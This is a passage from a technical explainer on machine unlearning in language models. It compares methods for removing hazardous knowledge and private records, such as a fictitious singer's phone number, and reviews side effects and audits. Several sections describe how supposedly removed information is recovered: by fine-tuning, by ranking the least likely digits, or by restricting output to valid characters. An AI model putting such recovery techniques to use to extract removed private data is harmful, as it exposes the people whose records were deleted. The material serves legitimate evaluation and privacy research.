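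The biology forget set consisted of research papers and contained no WMDP questions. CUT still lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on those questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

Unlearning also removes harmless knowledge of related subjects. The model kept its college biology but lost much of its introductory virology, and it lost ordinary computer security along with the dangerous kind. The retain set of Wikipedia articles did little to protect these subjects. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts from the same fields, but the method worked better without them because training on them tended to restore the removed knowledge. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for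 Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to disturbing all features of the activations alike when wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap.

The choice of c and of direction also matters. A fixed c may be too small for large activations, and *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes an adaptive version that scales c to the size of the original activation. The direction can change behaviour unrelated to the target. When *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one associated with truthfulness, the unlearned models did better on a test of truthful answers.

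### Why a private record needs finer aim

RMU's broad effect is useful for removing knowledge of a field but a disadvantage for removing a private record. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a small model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their majors. RMU reduced accuracy on the occupations to near chance, but accuracy on the same people's majors also fell from 99% to 19% (chance was 12.5%). Tuning the layer and other settings did not solve the problem. Questions about a person's occupation and major share a name and most of their context, so a method that moves all activations on the forget set to one point is unlikely to separate them.

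Weaker settings can leave too much of the target information in place. In the TOFU comparison of Di Gennaro and colleagues, RMU preserved the model's other abilities almost perfectly, but the model still assigned the true answers an average probability of about 0.90, against 0.99 before unlearning. Xu and colleagues cite another TOFU comparison in which RMU suppressed the target more strongly than a variant of NPO but reduced general ability more. For facts about people, RMU seems either to suppress too little or to damage the model's other abilities too much.

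One way to aim more precisely is to choose which tokens to forget. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Forgetting*, show a typical case, a text with an email address followed by a standard software licence. Gradient ascent on the whole text also makes the licence less likely, although the licence is public and useful. Their method, SeUL, applies gradient ascent only to the spans marked as sensitive:

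L_SeUL = sum of log p(token | preceding tokens), over the sensitive tokens only

They tested it on sets of 32 memorised texts. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it cut the accuracy of predicting sensitive tokens from 58.2% to 12.3%, compared with 22.3% for gradient ascent on the full texts. It also did less damage to conversation. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose on dialogue data from 9.0 to 16.3, compared with 21.0 for the full texts. That is still a large loss, and later methods limit it better, but sparing ordinary words can be applied in any method that works on token probabilities.

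SeUL also protects against abuse, such as someone adding common knowledge to a deletion request to make the model forget it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Donald Trump being the 45th US president to every text, the model could no longer complete that sentence after ordinary gradient ascent, but it still could after SeUL.

SeUL still has to find the sensitive tokens. Its quick version selects those to which the original model gives a below-average probability, assuming that private details are unusual. This may fail in the cases that matter most, because a model that has memorised Bohm's number gives its digits a high probability. If a request states the number, the developer can mark the digits directly.

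UnPII, the method of Jeon and colleagues, gives more weight to records that expose riskier personal details. It scores each kind of detail from 0 to 1 on seven risk factors, including how uniquely it identifies someone, how useful it is to an attacker and how hard it is to change. It then adds the weighted scores, plus a small constant for each factor, into a total r for all the details exposed together. The risk index is R = tanh(r), which lies between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the loss for each example by 1 + R. For a single detail with a weighted score of 0.6, r is 0.6 + 7 × 0.025 = 0.775 and R is about 0.65, so the loss is multiplied by about 1.65.

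This adjustment is mild, since even the riskiest record counts less than twice as much as it would without the index. The optimizer weakens it further. Zhang and colleagues point out that AdamW, which both groups used, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss, so only differences between examples can matter. On 1,700 synthetic examples, UnPII raised a combined score for forgetting and preservation by up to 5%, but slowed training by 27.5% on average. When gradient ascent was used to forget 5% of the data, performance dropped until the researchers changed a constant.

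The combined score also rises when a model forgets personal details outside the forget set. That makes sense for a developer who wants to remove all personal data, but if Bohm asks for her own number to be removed, the model should keep other people's records.

Aim can also mean changing the right parameters. Boglioni and colleagues could test this with LACUNA because they had confined each group's details to known parameters during training. They scored each method on how well its changes distinguished the parameters that held the target from the rest, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, the best ordinary method was SimNPO, a version of NPO that adjusts for answer length and doesn't need the original model, but it scored only 0.515. A method given the location of the addresses in the model scored 0.915, even though it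 used only gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

The two methods suppressed the email addresses in the model's outputs almost equally well, so outputs are weak evidence that a method has changed the parameters that store the information. Precisely targeting those parameters made the email addresses harder to recover than SimNPO did, but it had no such advantage for phone and driver's licence numbers. LACUNA may make precise targeting look more attainable than it is, because ordinary training does not confine a fact to assigned parameters.

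In another respect, the test was easier than Bohm's request, which requires the model to forget Bohm's phone number but retain other people's. The test's forget and retain sets always held different types of detail, because some methods performed poorly when both held the same type.

### Two methods from 2026

Margin self-correction (MASC), from Di Gennaro and colleagues, includes a rule for when to stop training. At each position in the forgotten text, it compares the score of the original next token with the combined scores of the model's k best alternatives. It lowers the original token's score if that token is clearly ahead, and the forget term at that position is zero if the token has already fallen far enough behind. Training ends once few enough original tokens in a small sample of the forget set are still ahead. A KL retain term limits other changes to the model's behavior.

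This also limits how likely the model is to reproduce the whole text. If the original token has a probability of at most ρ at n positions, the probability of the full text is at most ρ^n. For seven digits with one token each and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 0.5⁷, or about 1 in 128. The same ρ would be low enough for a page of a novel, where n runs into the hundreds, but it is far too high for a phone number, which an attacker could then recover by asking a few hundred times. To bring the limit down to one in ten million, the chance of guessing seven random digits, ρ would have to be 0.1. The limit also applies only to the prompt in the forget set, not to a reworded question.

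MASC's main gain is speed. On TOFU, it finished in 88 seconds, against 305 to 983 seconds for the other methods, and the model kept its general ability. On the Harry Potter books, it took 65 seconds and lowered the score on retained material only from 69.1 to 65.3. On the news articles, that score fell from 54.9 to 23.1, so stopping early does not always prevent damage. Di Gennaro and colleagues tested MASC on invented authors, news and novels, but not on a hazardous field or on bare identifiers like phone numbers.

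Shkabrii and colleagues tested their method, PINT, on both kinds of target. They start from the fact that a model can only reproduce a memorised text if its final activations carry information about the next token. PINT therefore reduces the statistical dependence between the two, using a measure called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For m positions in the forget set it is

HSIC = (1/m²) × tr(K H L H)

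The matrix K records how similar the activations are for each pair of positions, and L records whether the two positions have the same next token. H subtracts the averages, and tr sums the diagonal of the product. The value is high when positions with the same next token have similar activations. With suitable similarity measures, the underlying quantity is zero exactly when activations and next tokens are independent. The retain term is like RMU's but is applied at the final layer.

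This requires less than RMU does, because activations can still differ from one another as long as the differences do not reveal the next token. In the test with occupations and majors, PINT lowered accuracy on the occupations to near chance and kept accuracy on the majors at 97%. It also worked on hazardous knowledge at a larger scale. In a 70-billion-parameter model, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, with a loss of only 0.2 points on MMLU. Across eight settings, PINT averaged 0.95 on a score for the trade-off between forgetting and general ability, where 1 is ideal and the best other method reached 0.90.

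Shkabrii and colleagues also prove that a low HSIC limits how much a model memorises beyond what it could guess. The limit includes a factor that depends on the unlearned model, so a developer cannot guarantee a result before unlearning. In their experiments, this factor never cancelled the benefit of a low HSIC. PINT looks like the best candidate so far for serving both targets, but the personal data in its tests consisted of invented biographies and an attribute with eight possible values. A seven-digit number would be a stricter test because almost no leakage is tolerable.

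### Filtering the data before training

All these methods start from a model that has already learned the target. A developer can instead filter the target out of the training data. This is feasible for a hazardous field because the developer chooses the subject before training and much of the material is in recognisable documents, such as research papers on altering viruses. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

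Li and colleagues had objected that users can put filtered knowledge back by training the model further. They can, if they have the right documents, but a model that has never seen the material has to learn it from the beginning, whereas one that only suppresses it may need only a little training to recover it. Filtering also cannot stop a model from inferring dangerous information from general chemistry, and every change to what counts as part of the field requires another pretraining run.

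Personal data are harder to filter, partly because Bohm will probably discover the problem only once the model is in use, when filtering means retraining. Private details are also scattered through otherwise harmless text. When Wang and colleagues had people mark the sensitive parts of 50 memorised texts, these made up 3.1% of the text on average. Discarding every document that contains a private detail would mostly remove harmless text, so the filter has to find the details themselves.

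Automatic tools find them unreliably. In the same 50 texts, a standard program for recognising names, places and similar items marked about 19 passages per text, compared with 1.8 for the human readers, but covered only 5.3% of what the readers had marked. A language model covered 75.1%. Today's models would probably do better, but they would still have to account for context. A pattern search can find every phone number in a corpus, but it cannot distinguish Bohm's private number from a shop's customer line.

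An imperfect filter can still help, because memorisation depends heavily on repetition. If a dozen pages carry Bohm's number and a filter catches three quarters of them, only three remain, which makes word-for-word recall much less likely. For sensitive data that stay in the corpus, Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining memorisation to chosen parameters during training, so that the developer would know which parameters to change when a deletion request arrives.

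## What else is forgotten or exposed when one target is removed

An unlearning method changes parameters that the target shares with everything else the model has learned, so removing one item can weaken others and make some of them easier to extract. Removing a field of knowledge mostly damages related subjects, but when the target is private records, it is much harder to predict whose details the model will forget or reveal.

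### How an update on one item reaches another

Suppose a developer takes one small step of gradient ascent on Teresa Bohm's number. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss on her number rises as that parameter increases. The step moves each parameter in proportion to its entry. Write g_B for this gradient, g_i for the gradient of the loss on some other item i, and η for the step size. The loss on the other item then changes by roughly

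change in loss on i ≈ η × (g_i · g_B)

The dot product g_i · g_B multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It measures gradient similarity, which is how much two items depend on the same parameters in the same direction.

A model with three parameters illustrates the possible outcomes. Suppose Bohm's gradient is (2, −1, 0) and the step size is 0.1, so the loss on her number rises by about 0.5. If another singer's number has the gradient (1, −1, 3), its loss rises by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0) = 0.3, and the model partly forgets that number too. A number with the gradient (0, 0, 4) is unaffected. If the gradient is (−1, 1, 0), the loss falls by 0.3, and the model becomes more likely to give that number even though the update did not target it.

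Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out the damage for a simple linear model that unlearns one training example by gradient ascent. They measured it against retraining, so that only unnecessary harm counts. Apart from a term that shrinks as the data grow, the extra squared error on a retained example is proportional to

(x_q · x_f)²

where x_q and x_f are the features of the retained and the deleted example. Doubling the overlap quadruples the harm. They saw a similar pattern in an image classifier for handwritten digits. When they removed the nines, accuracy fell furthest on the digits that the classifier represented most like a nine.

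Their analysis also shows a limit of retain sets. After a simple classifier unlearned by training on random labels, further training on all the retained examples restored its agreement with the retrained reference on those examples, but not on new ones close to the forget set. Language models are far more complicated, but this result is consistent with the experiments on invented authors, where a retain set helped only if it contained facts close to the target.

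### In a field, forgetting follows meaning

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far the damage spreads in biology. They identified 584 topics behind the WMDP biology questions, looked up about 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about them, 352,961 in all. At distance x from the target, the ripple effect is

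R(x) = average of (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after), over topics at distance x

The distance comes from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. For the anthrax attacks of 2001, the nearest articles cover anthrax as a weapon and the bacterium that causes it. An article about a data leak at a genetic-testing company is slightly further away.

They tested eight methods, including RMU, on a chat model with 8 billion parameters. All eight reduced accuracy most on topics close to the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. Two methods caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU had found little loss of general knowledge, because damage to a few neighbouring subjects barely changes an average over 57. When Rinberg and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on three other model families, accuracy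 varied with distance in nearly the same way, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

Accuracy fell much further on the WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the concepts largely intact. This doesn't explain RMU's results well, because its forget set consisted of research papers, not WMDP questions. The new questions may cover more general facts, which appear in encyclopedias but rarely in specialist papers. Whatever the reason, a model can score low on WMDP and still know the surrounding subject well.

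### Whether private records behave the same way

Hu and colleagues describe the records of different people as largely disentangled, which suggests that a model could forget one person's details and keep everyone else's. Chen and colleagues tested this with the emails of Enron, an American energy company whose correspondence a federal regulator made public. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, on the emails and on news articles. They then asked the model for each person's details, always using "Tell me the" followed by the type of detail and the name.

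In the main tests, the developer has found only 20% or 50% of the private records but wants the model to forget all of them. Chen and colleagues applied 19 methods and then tried to recover the details by asking directly, by asking after putting worked examples in the prompt, and by asking after fine-tuning the model on 50 examples. The table shows the share of details recovered in the 20% case, along with a score for answering questions about the news.

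| Model | Direct question | With examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Retrained reference | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| DPO | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% | 29.0 |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

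For the unlearned models, these figures cover the records in the forget set. The figures for records the developer had not found were almost the same. After gradient ascent, the model gave 0.4% of the details in these unfound records when asked directly, and 54.7% after it was then fine-tuned. Even when the forget set held only 5% of the records, gradient ascent and NPO reduced recovery through direct questions to below 1% for both found and unfound records.

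Forgetting thus spread from one person's details to another's, even though the details were unrelated in meaning. Chen and colleagues could count this as a success because every record in the collection was a target. If only Bohm asks for removal, the same effect is harmful because the model may also lose contact details it should give, such as the number of a village surgery. The fixed wording of the questions may have contributed to this spread. A model can learn not to answer any question of that form, which would hide every record without removing any. The high recovery after fine-tuning is consistent with this explanation.

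Chen and colleagues then asked which of the unfound records a model forgets most. They gave each record a forgetting score:

log p(before unlearning) − log p(after unlearning)

Here p is the probability of the private detail after the question. They compared this score with several measures of how close the record was to the forget set. Gradient similarity was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Similarity between the model's internal activations reached at most 0.36, and only in the later layers. The network of who wrote to whom did not predict the score (−0.05). One address with especially close email links to the forget set had a score of −3.74. With natural logarithms, this means that unlearning made the model about 42 times more likely to produce it.

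Chen and colleagues conclude that private records differ from general knowledge because forgetting spreads through shared update directions, not through relations that people can interpret. Their evidence about update directions is weaker than it looks, because the approximation at the start of this section predicts a link between gradient similarity and forgetting for any content, and they measured it only for personal details. Their measure also depends on the size of the gradients, so a record may score highly simply because almost any update affects it.

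The email network is a better test of the contrast but a poor measure of how two addresses are related. Two employees who never wrote to each other can share a first name and a company domain. Similar wording may link private records the way similar meaning links subjects in a field. The two cases would still differ in practice, because a developer can list the subjects close to virology and test them, but has no comparable list of the people whose details resemble Bohm's inside the model.

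Gradient similarity can also help choose a forget set. Chen and colleagues selected the 10% of records whose gradients best matched the average gradient of the whole set and applied gradient ascent to those alone. Recovery after fine-tuning fell to 32.2%, about the same as with a random half of the records. However, computing that average requires all the records, so the technique saves training time only for a developer who has already found them.

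### Why fine-tuning brings records back

For 15 of the 19 methods, recovery after fine-tuning exceeded direct recovery by more than 50 percentage points. To find the cause, Chen and colleagues compared the original and unlearned models layer by layer using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is 1 when two models arrange the same examples in the same way. For NPO, the score stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28 and then fell sharply. Most of the network processed the records as before, and only the last layers kept the details out of the answers. RMU changed the middle layers more, with a score of 0.83 at layer 20, but the model also lost most of its ability to answer questions about the news.

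Representation anchoring unlearning is a variant of RMU intended to keep its benefit without the damage. It replaces RMU's random direction with the base model's activations at several layers. Starting from layer 20, it left 34.1% of the known and 30.4% of the unfound details recoverable after fine-tuning, and the news score stayed at 27.7. Starting at layer 16 or 24 left nearly half of the details recoverable. The method needs a copy of the model from before it learned the private details. A developer has one if the model learned them in fine-tuning, but if Bohm's number was in the pretraining data, no such copy exists.

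### Why a model that never saw the records can still produce them

The retrained reference model's fine-tuning data contained none of the emails, yet the model gave 5.0% of the details with examples in the prompt and 13.1% after further fine-tuning. Many of these were probably guesses, since the question includes the person's name and a few examples show how a company builds its email addresses from names. Some of the emails may also have been in LLaMA's pretraining data, since they have been public for two decades.

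The useful figure is therefore each model's excess over the reference. After fine-tuning, this is 60.6 − 13.1 = 47.5 points for the original model and 41.2 points for gradient ascent, so about 87% of the excess remained after unlearning, compared with 11% for RMU. The comparison slightly overstates how much remained under both methods, because their models were trained on the 50 examples ten times and the other two models only three times.

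On GPT-2-Large, a much older model, fine-tuning recovered 46.7% of the details from the original model and 42.1% from the reference, so hardly any of the recovery depended on having trained on the emails. Gradient ascent lowered recovery to 22.7%, well below the reference, but it also left the model with a score of zero on news questions. The model had lost nearly all its abilities, including the ability to guess the details.

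*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports the same problem with longer texts. A model retrained without any text that shared a sequence of n words or tokens with certain memorised passages still completed some of them word for word. This happened either because near-copies remained in the data or because the text was easy to predict. If a retrained model produced Bohm's seven digits, a missed copy would be the more likely cause.

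The results on TOFU's invented authors are less consistent. Chen and colleagues used 424 questions about the authors' birthplaces and dates of birth, and their retrained reference model gave 0% of the answers when asked directly, 0% with examples and 2.1% after fine-tuning. But *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model retrained without the forget set still revealed a considerable share of TOFU's answers. That model was trained on the remaining authors, whose lives resemble those of the missing ones. Its questions also covered more than births, and a guess about a novelist's favourite themes is far more likely to be right than a guess at a birthday.

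The close match between known and unfound records also disappeared on TOFU. After gradient ascent and fine-tuning, the model gave 26.2% of the answers in the forget set but only 8.8% of the others. For NPO, the figures were 38.1% and 17.4%. The original model had given 41.8%, so forgetting still spread to answers outside the forget set. After fine-tuning, those answers were harder to recover than the targets, possibly because the fine-tuning examples overlapped more with the forget set. Whatever the cause, the Enron result does not mean that targeted and untargeted records are always affected similarly.

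A correct answer is also weak evidence that a model still remembers a person's record when many people share that answer. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, found that shared attributes such as nationality survived unlearning more often than addresses or birth dates. Of its 60 people, 41 had "None" recorded as their medication. Training on the retain set keeps reinforcing that common answer, so the model may still give it for a person whose own record no longer influences it.

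### Records exposed by removal and retraining

Removal can also expose people whose details seemed safe. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) first described this in image classifiers. Removing the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack and retraining made other examples vulnerable to the same attack. As a result, removal was more than six times less effective than expected.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the effect in language models. They inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL on it. They then gave the model 25,000 short prompts from the web, always took the most probable continuation, and recorded which training addresses appeared. When they deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the base model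 again and repeated the prompts, the deleted addresses no longer appeared, but other training addresses appeared that had not appeared before. The prompts produced no more addresses after four rounds of removal and retraining.

Retraining might reveal different addresses by chance, so Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the unchanged data. In all five trials, the models trained after a removal revealed more distinct addresses than those trained without one. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, so the effect does not depend on removing the most exposed records first.

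The newly exposed addresses were already about as predictable to the first model as the ones it had revealed, and more predictable than those that never appeared. The testing method may partly explain why they were exposed only after the removal. Suppose that after some prompt a model assigns Bohm's number a probability of 0.5 and the choir secretary's 0.3. A tester who takes only the most probable continuation sees Bohm's number. If the developer retrains without it, the secretary's number may come first, even if the model has learned it no better than before.

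The standard definition of unlearning treats retraining as the ideal result, so a method that imitated retraining perfectly would count as successful even though it would also reproduce the new exposures. Retraining remains the right standard for whether Bohm's pages still influence the model, but a developer who wants to protect the choir secretary has to test her record separately after each removal.

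Borkar and colleagues studied only email addresses and did not test methods that adjust a finished model. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, one address became 42 times more likely, which suggests that such methods can expose people too.

Adding data can have an even larger effect, which matters because scheduled retraining usually adds new text as well as carrying out deletion requests. When Borkar and colleagues sampled from the more likely continuations instead of always taking the top one, a model trained on half the addresses revealed 57 and a model trained on all of them revealed 283. Both training sets, and smaller ones, included the first tenth of the addresses, and the number extracted from that tenth rose more than sevenfold as more addresses were added.

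Later training can also make a model output an email address that it seemed not to have memorised. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases. When they removed the later texts containing names that appear in those addresses and repeated that stretch of training, only 10 of the addresses could still be extracted. Overlapping pieces of text were the best predictor of which addresses would become extractable, which supports the idea that similar wording links private records. Even if a model does not reveal Bohm's email address in a test today, it may do so after the developer trains it on a page about another Teresa.

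The new risk can even fall on the person who asked for removal. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* reports that a model may stop answering questions about a person's attribute but still name the person when given the attribute. In some cases, suppressing direct answers made it easier to confirm that separate pieces of information belonged to the same person.

### How the wording of the training text matters

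Some of these side effects depend on how the training text presented the facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught models the same facts about invented people in different forms, then tried to remove some of those facts. They used gradient ascent and task vectors. The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting parameter change from the original model.

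They ran each method at increasing strength and recorded how much of the target and of the other facts remained. Their score is the area under the resulting curve, adjusted for how well the model knew the facts at the start. Higher scores are better, and a score of 0.5 means the target and the other facts disappear at the same rate, so the method is not selective.

In 44 of 48 comparisons, models that had learned each fact in three wordings did at least as well as models that had learned it in one, though the difference was often only a few hundredths. This is surprising because more wordings should strengthen the memory. In a later version of the study, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) found that learning the target in several wordings made it harder to remove, while learning the other facts in several wordings made them easier to preserve. When models learned both in several wordings, the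 gain in preservation outweighed the added difficulty of removal.

Varied wording may hurt Bohm without helping her. If a dozen sites present her number in different ways, it becomes harder to remove, and she has no influence over how often the corpus repeats everything else. In virology, both the dangerous facts and the harmless ones around them appear in many wordings, so the net effect is harder to predict.

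Mixing several facts in one passage had a clearer effect. One training passage gave a man's birth year, home state, job, wife and children in two sentences. The table shows the scores for gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B when the forget set reworded each fact in several ways.

| Training text and target | Score |
|---|---|
| One fact per text, remove single facts | 0.64 |
| Several facts woven into a passage, remove single facts | 0.49 |
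| Several facts woven into a passage, remove everything about a person | 0.55 |
| Several facts per passage, each in its own sentence, remove single facts | 0.60 |

When the passage interwove the facts, the model forgot the others as fast as the target. Wu and colleagues suggest that the shared wording links the facts during learning. Gradient updates from the same sentences probably make those facts rely on many of the same parameters.

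Private records may therefore not be independent of the other facts a model learns. Bohm's number has no logical connection with her lesson times or her role in the choir, but a model trained on a page that mentions all three in one sentence can learn to link them. Removing everything about her might then be easier than removing only the number. Textbooks mix dangerous and harmless virology in the same way, but there the developer usually has to keep the harmless material.

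Wu and colleagues propose that developers rewrite training text so that details people may later want removed stand in separate sentences. The proposal makes sense for facts whose status is unclear, such as a celebrity's family ties, which some people want forgotten and others don't mind. If developers can recognise a detail as sensitive in advance, as with a phone number, they could delete it instead. The experiments covered only fine-tuning of models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the benefit for facts learned in pretraining is still a conjecture.

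## Testing whether the information is gone

After unlearning, a model that no longer gives Teresa Bohm's number may have lost it, or may still hold it and answer with something else. In a recovery test, the tester tries to extract the number anyway. What the test can show depends on the tester's level of access to the model and on whether the target is a single value or a whole field of knowledge.

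### What an auditor can check

Chatbot users see only the text the model writes. An auditor with a copy of the parameters can also read the probability of every possible next token, inspect the activations at each layer, change the rule for choosing the next token, and train the model further. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same access.

Hu and colleagues audited only methods that change the parameters, since an auditor can simply take away a prompt instruction or an output filter. The auditor receives the unlearned model, the details of the method and the forgotten questions without their answers. Write α for the error in the model's ordinary answers and β for the error after the auditor's attempt at recovery. The difference

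Δ = α − β

measures how much the model held but did not show. A better auditor might lower β further, so Δ is a minimum.

What would it mean for the number to be gone? Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition. Suppose Bohm's number had been a different one all along. If unlearning had truly removed it, the final parameters would not be predictably different. With Y for the fact, θ for the parameters before unlearning and U for the unlearning procedure, this is

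I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could realistically guess, which suits a phone number.

It suits virology less well, because much of the field follows from the rest of biology and there is no single fact Y to check. A tester can only ask a sample of questions, and each of Deeb and Roger's test sets contained 157. If a model had kept 1% of a field's facts, there would be about a one in five chance (0.99¹⁵⁷) that 157 random questions would miss all of them. Deeb and Roger also had to leave out questions that tested skills, because such questions rely on shared facts, so learning the answers to some would help a model answer the others. Their method therefore cannot show whether a model has lost a capability such as programming.

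### How a very low probability gives a digit away

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the true answer and doesn't stop when the model reaches ignorance. Take the first digit of Bohm's number, which is 5, and suppose for simplicity that the model gives the other nine digits equal scores. If the score of 5 exceeds theirs by s, then among the ten digits

p(5) = eˢ / (eˢ + 9)

The table follows s as unlearning lowers it from 4.5 to −4.5.

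| Stage | p(5) | Each other digit | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, s = 4.5 | 0.909 | 0.010 | 5 is the most likely |
| Partway, s = 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | Nothing |
| After more gradient ascent, s = −4.5 | 0.001 | 0.111 | 5 is the least likely |

Only the middle row looks like a model that was never trained on the number. In the last row the model almost never writes 5, so an auditor who picks the least likely digit finds 5 as reliably as one who picked the most likely digit before unlearning, even though a user would conclude that the model had forgotten it. Both auditors recover the whole digit from the parameters, which is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information.

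The auditor can continue through the number, adding each chosen digit to the prompt before choosing the next. A model with no information about the number would rank all seven true digits last only once in ten million tries, so one complete match is close to proof that the model still holds the number. No similar test works for an explanation of how a virus spreads, because it has no fixed length and no short list of valid characters.

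### An audit of 400 invented people

Hu and colleagues used this idea on a large scale. They combined 20 first names with 20 last names to make 400 people, and gave each one a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They phrased each question four ways, which produced 6,400 question-and-answer pairs, and trained two open models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, on them. DeepSeek-7B could then reproduce every answer exactly.

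They then applied five unlearning methods to one kind of detail at a time. Three used gradient ascent, either alone, with ordinary training on a retain set, or with a KL retain term. The other two were NPO and training on "I don't know" answers. The forget set covered 20 people for birth years and blood types, but only five for postcodes and insurance numbers. The retain set was ten times larger and held the same kind of detail for other people with the same first names, so the model had to distinguish between similar records.

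To recover a postcode, the researchers gave the model the question and the beginning of the answer, then chose the least likely valid character at each position, alternating between letters and digits as Canadian postcodes do. Without this restriction, the least likely token in the whole vocabulary would usually have nothing to do with postcodes. After gradient ascent with a KL retain term, DeepSeek-7B answered the question about the postcode of Taylor Zimmerman, an invented person, with a string of sevens, sixes and eights. The most likely valid characters spelled J7B1B1, but the least likely ones spelled the correct postcode, N5J2E7.

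With this method, the model's ordinary answers had a 100% error on postcodes, but choosing the least likely characters recovered nearly 97%. Hu and colleagues describe this as 97% of the postcodes, but their measure is the average share of correct characters. Five postcodes have 30 characters in total, so one wrong character would give this result.

The next table shows errors for two other details from one set of runs, where 0 means full recovery.

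| Method | Year, asked directly | Year, least likely digits | Insurance number, asked directly | Insurance number, least likely digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| With retain-set training | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| With KL retain term | 0.85 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The error for a year is its distance from the true year divided by 20, capped at 1. Random guesses between 1975 and 2005 would have an average error of about 0.49. By that standard, retain-set training left little trace of the birth years, but most of the insurance numbers were still recoverable.

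More unlearning could make the leak worse. As gradient ascent with retain-set training continued, the model's ordinary answers became steadily less accurate and the recovered answers more accurate.

The control was a reference model retrained without the forgotten details. Choosing its least likely characters did not change the error for postcodes and insurance numbers, and changed it slightly, in opposite directions, for blood types and birth years. The procedure therefore does not produce correct answers from a model that was never trained on them.

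NPO did better. It pushes less against an answer as that answer becomes less likely, which probably keeps the true value from being ranked last. Asked for Zimmerman's postcode, the NPO model gave a well-formed but false one, J2M1N4. Hu and colleagues treat its fairly low error on birth years, 0.55 in their main run, as a sign of incomplete forgetting. But random guessing would score about the same, so the figure is also consistent with the model having forgotten the years.

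They found better evidence of a trace by listing the model's N most likely valid postcodes and measuring how close the best one was to the real postcode. For every N from 10 upwards, the model's best postcode was closer than the best of N random postcodes, and insurance numbers gave a similar result. NPO had hidden the details better than gradient ascent but had not completely removed them, at least for these five people.

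When Hu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the recovery method could no longer recover the forgotten details from several models, but those models also lost much of their accuracy on other people's details. In one case that accuracy fell nearly to zero.

### When the model has learned to say "I don't know"

Training on refusals leaves the opposite kind of trace, because it never directly lowers the probability of the true answer. Suppose that after unlearning, the words of a refusal have a total probability of 98%, the true first digit of Bohm's number has 1.8%, and the other nine digits share 0.2%. The model will nearly always refuse, but if an auditor allows only digits, the probability of the true one rises to 0.018/0.020, or 90%.

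For these models, Hu and colleagues therefore chose the most likely valid characters.

| Detail | DeepSeek-7B, asked directly | DeepSeek-7B, valid characters only | Qwen3-8B, asked directly | Qwen3-8B, valid characters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

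On DeepSeek-7B, the error for birth years fell from 0.82 to 0.03, an average error of about seven months. The 0.82 mostly reflects refusals, because an answer without a year is scored as completely wrong, so it is almost no evidence of what the model had kept.

### Storing the parameters at lower precision

Operators often store a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization. This can undo unlearning by accident. With N bits, each parameter in a block is rounded to the nearest multiple of

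step = (largest absolute value in the block) / 2^(N−1)

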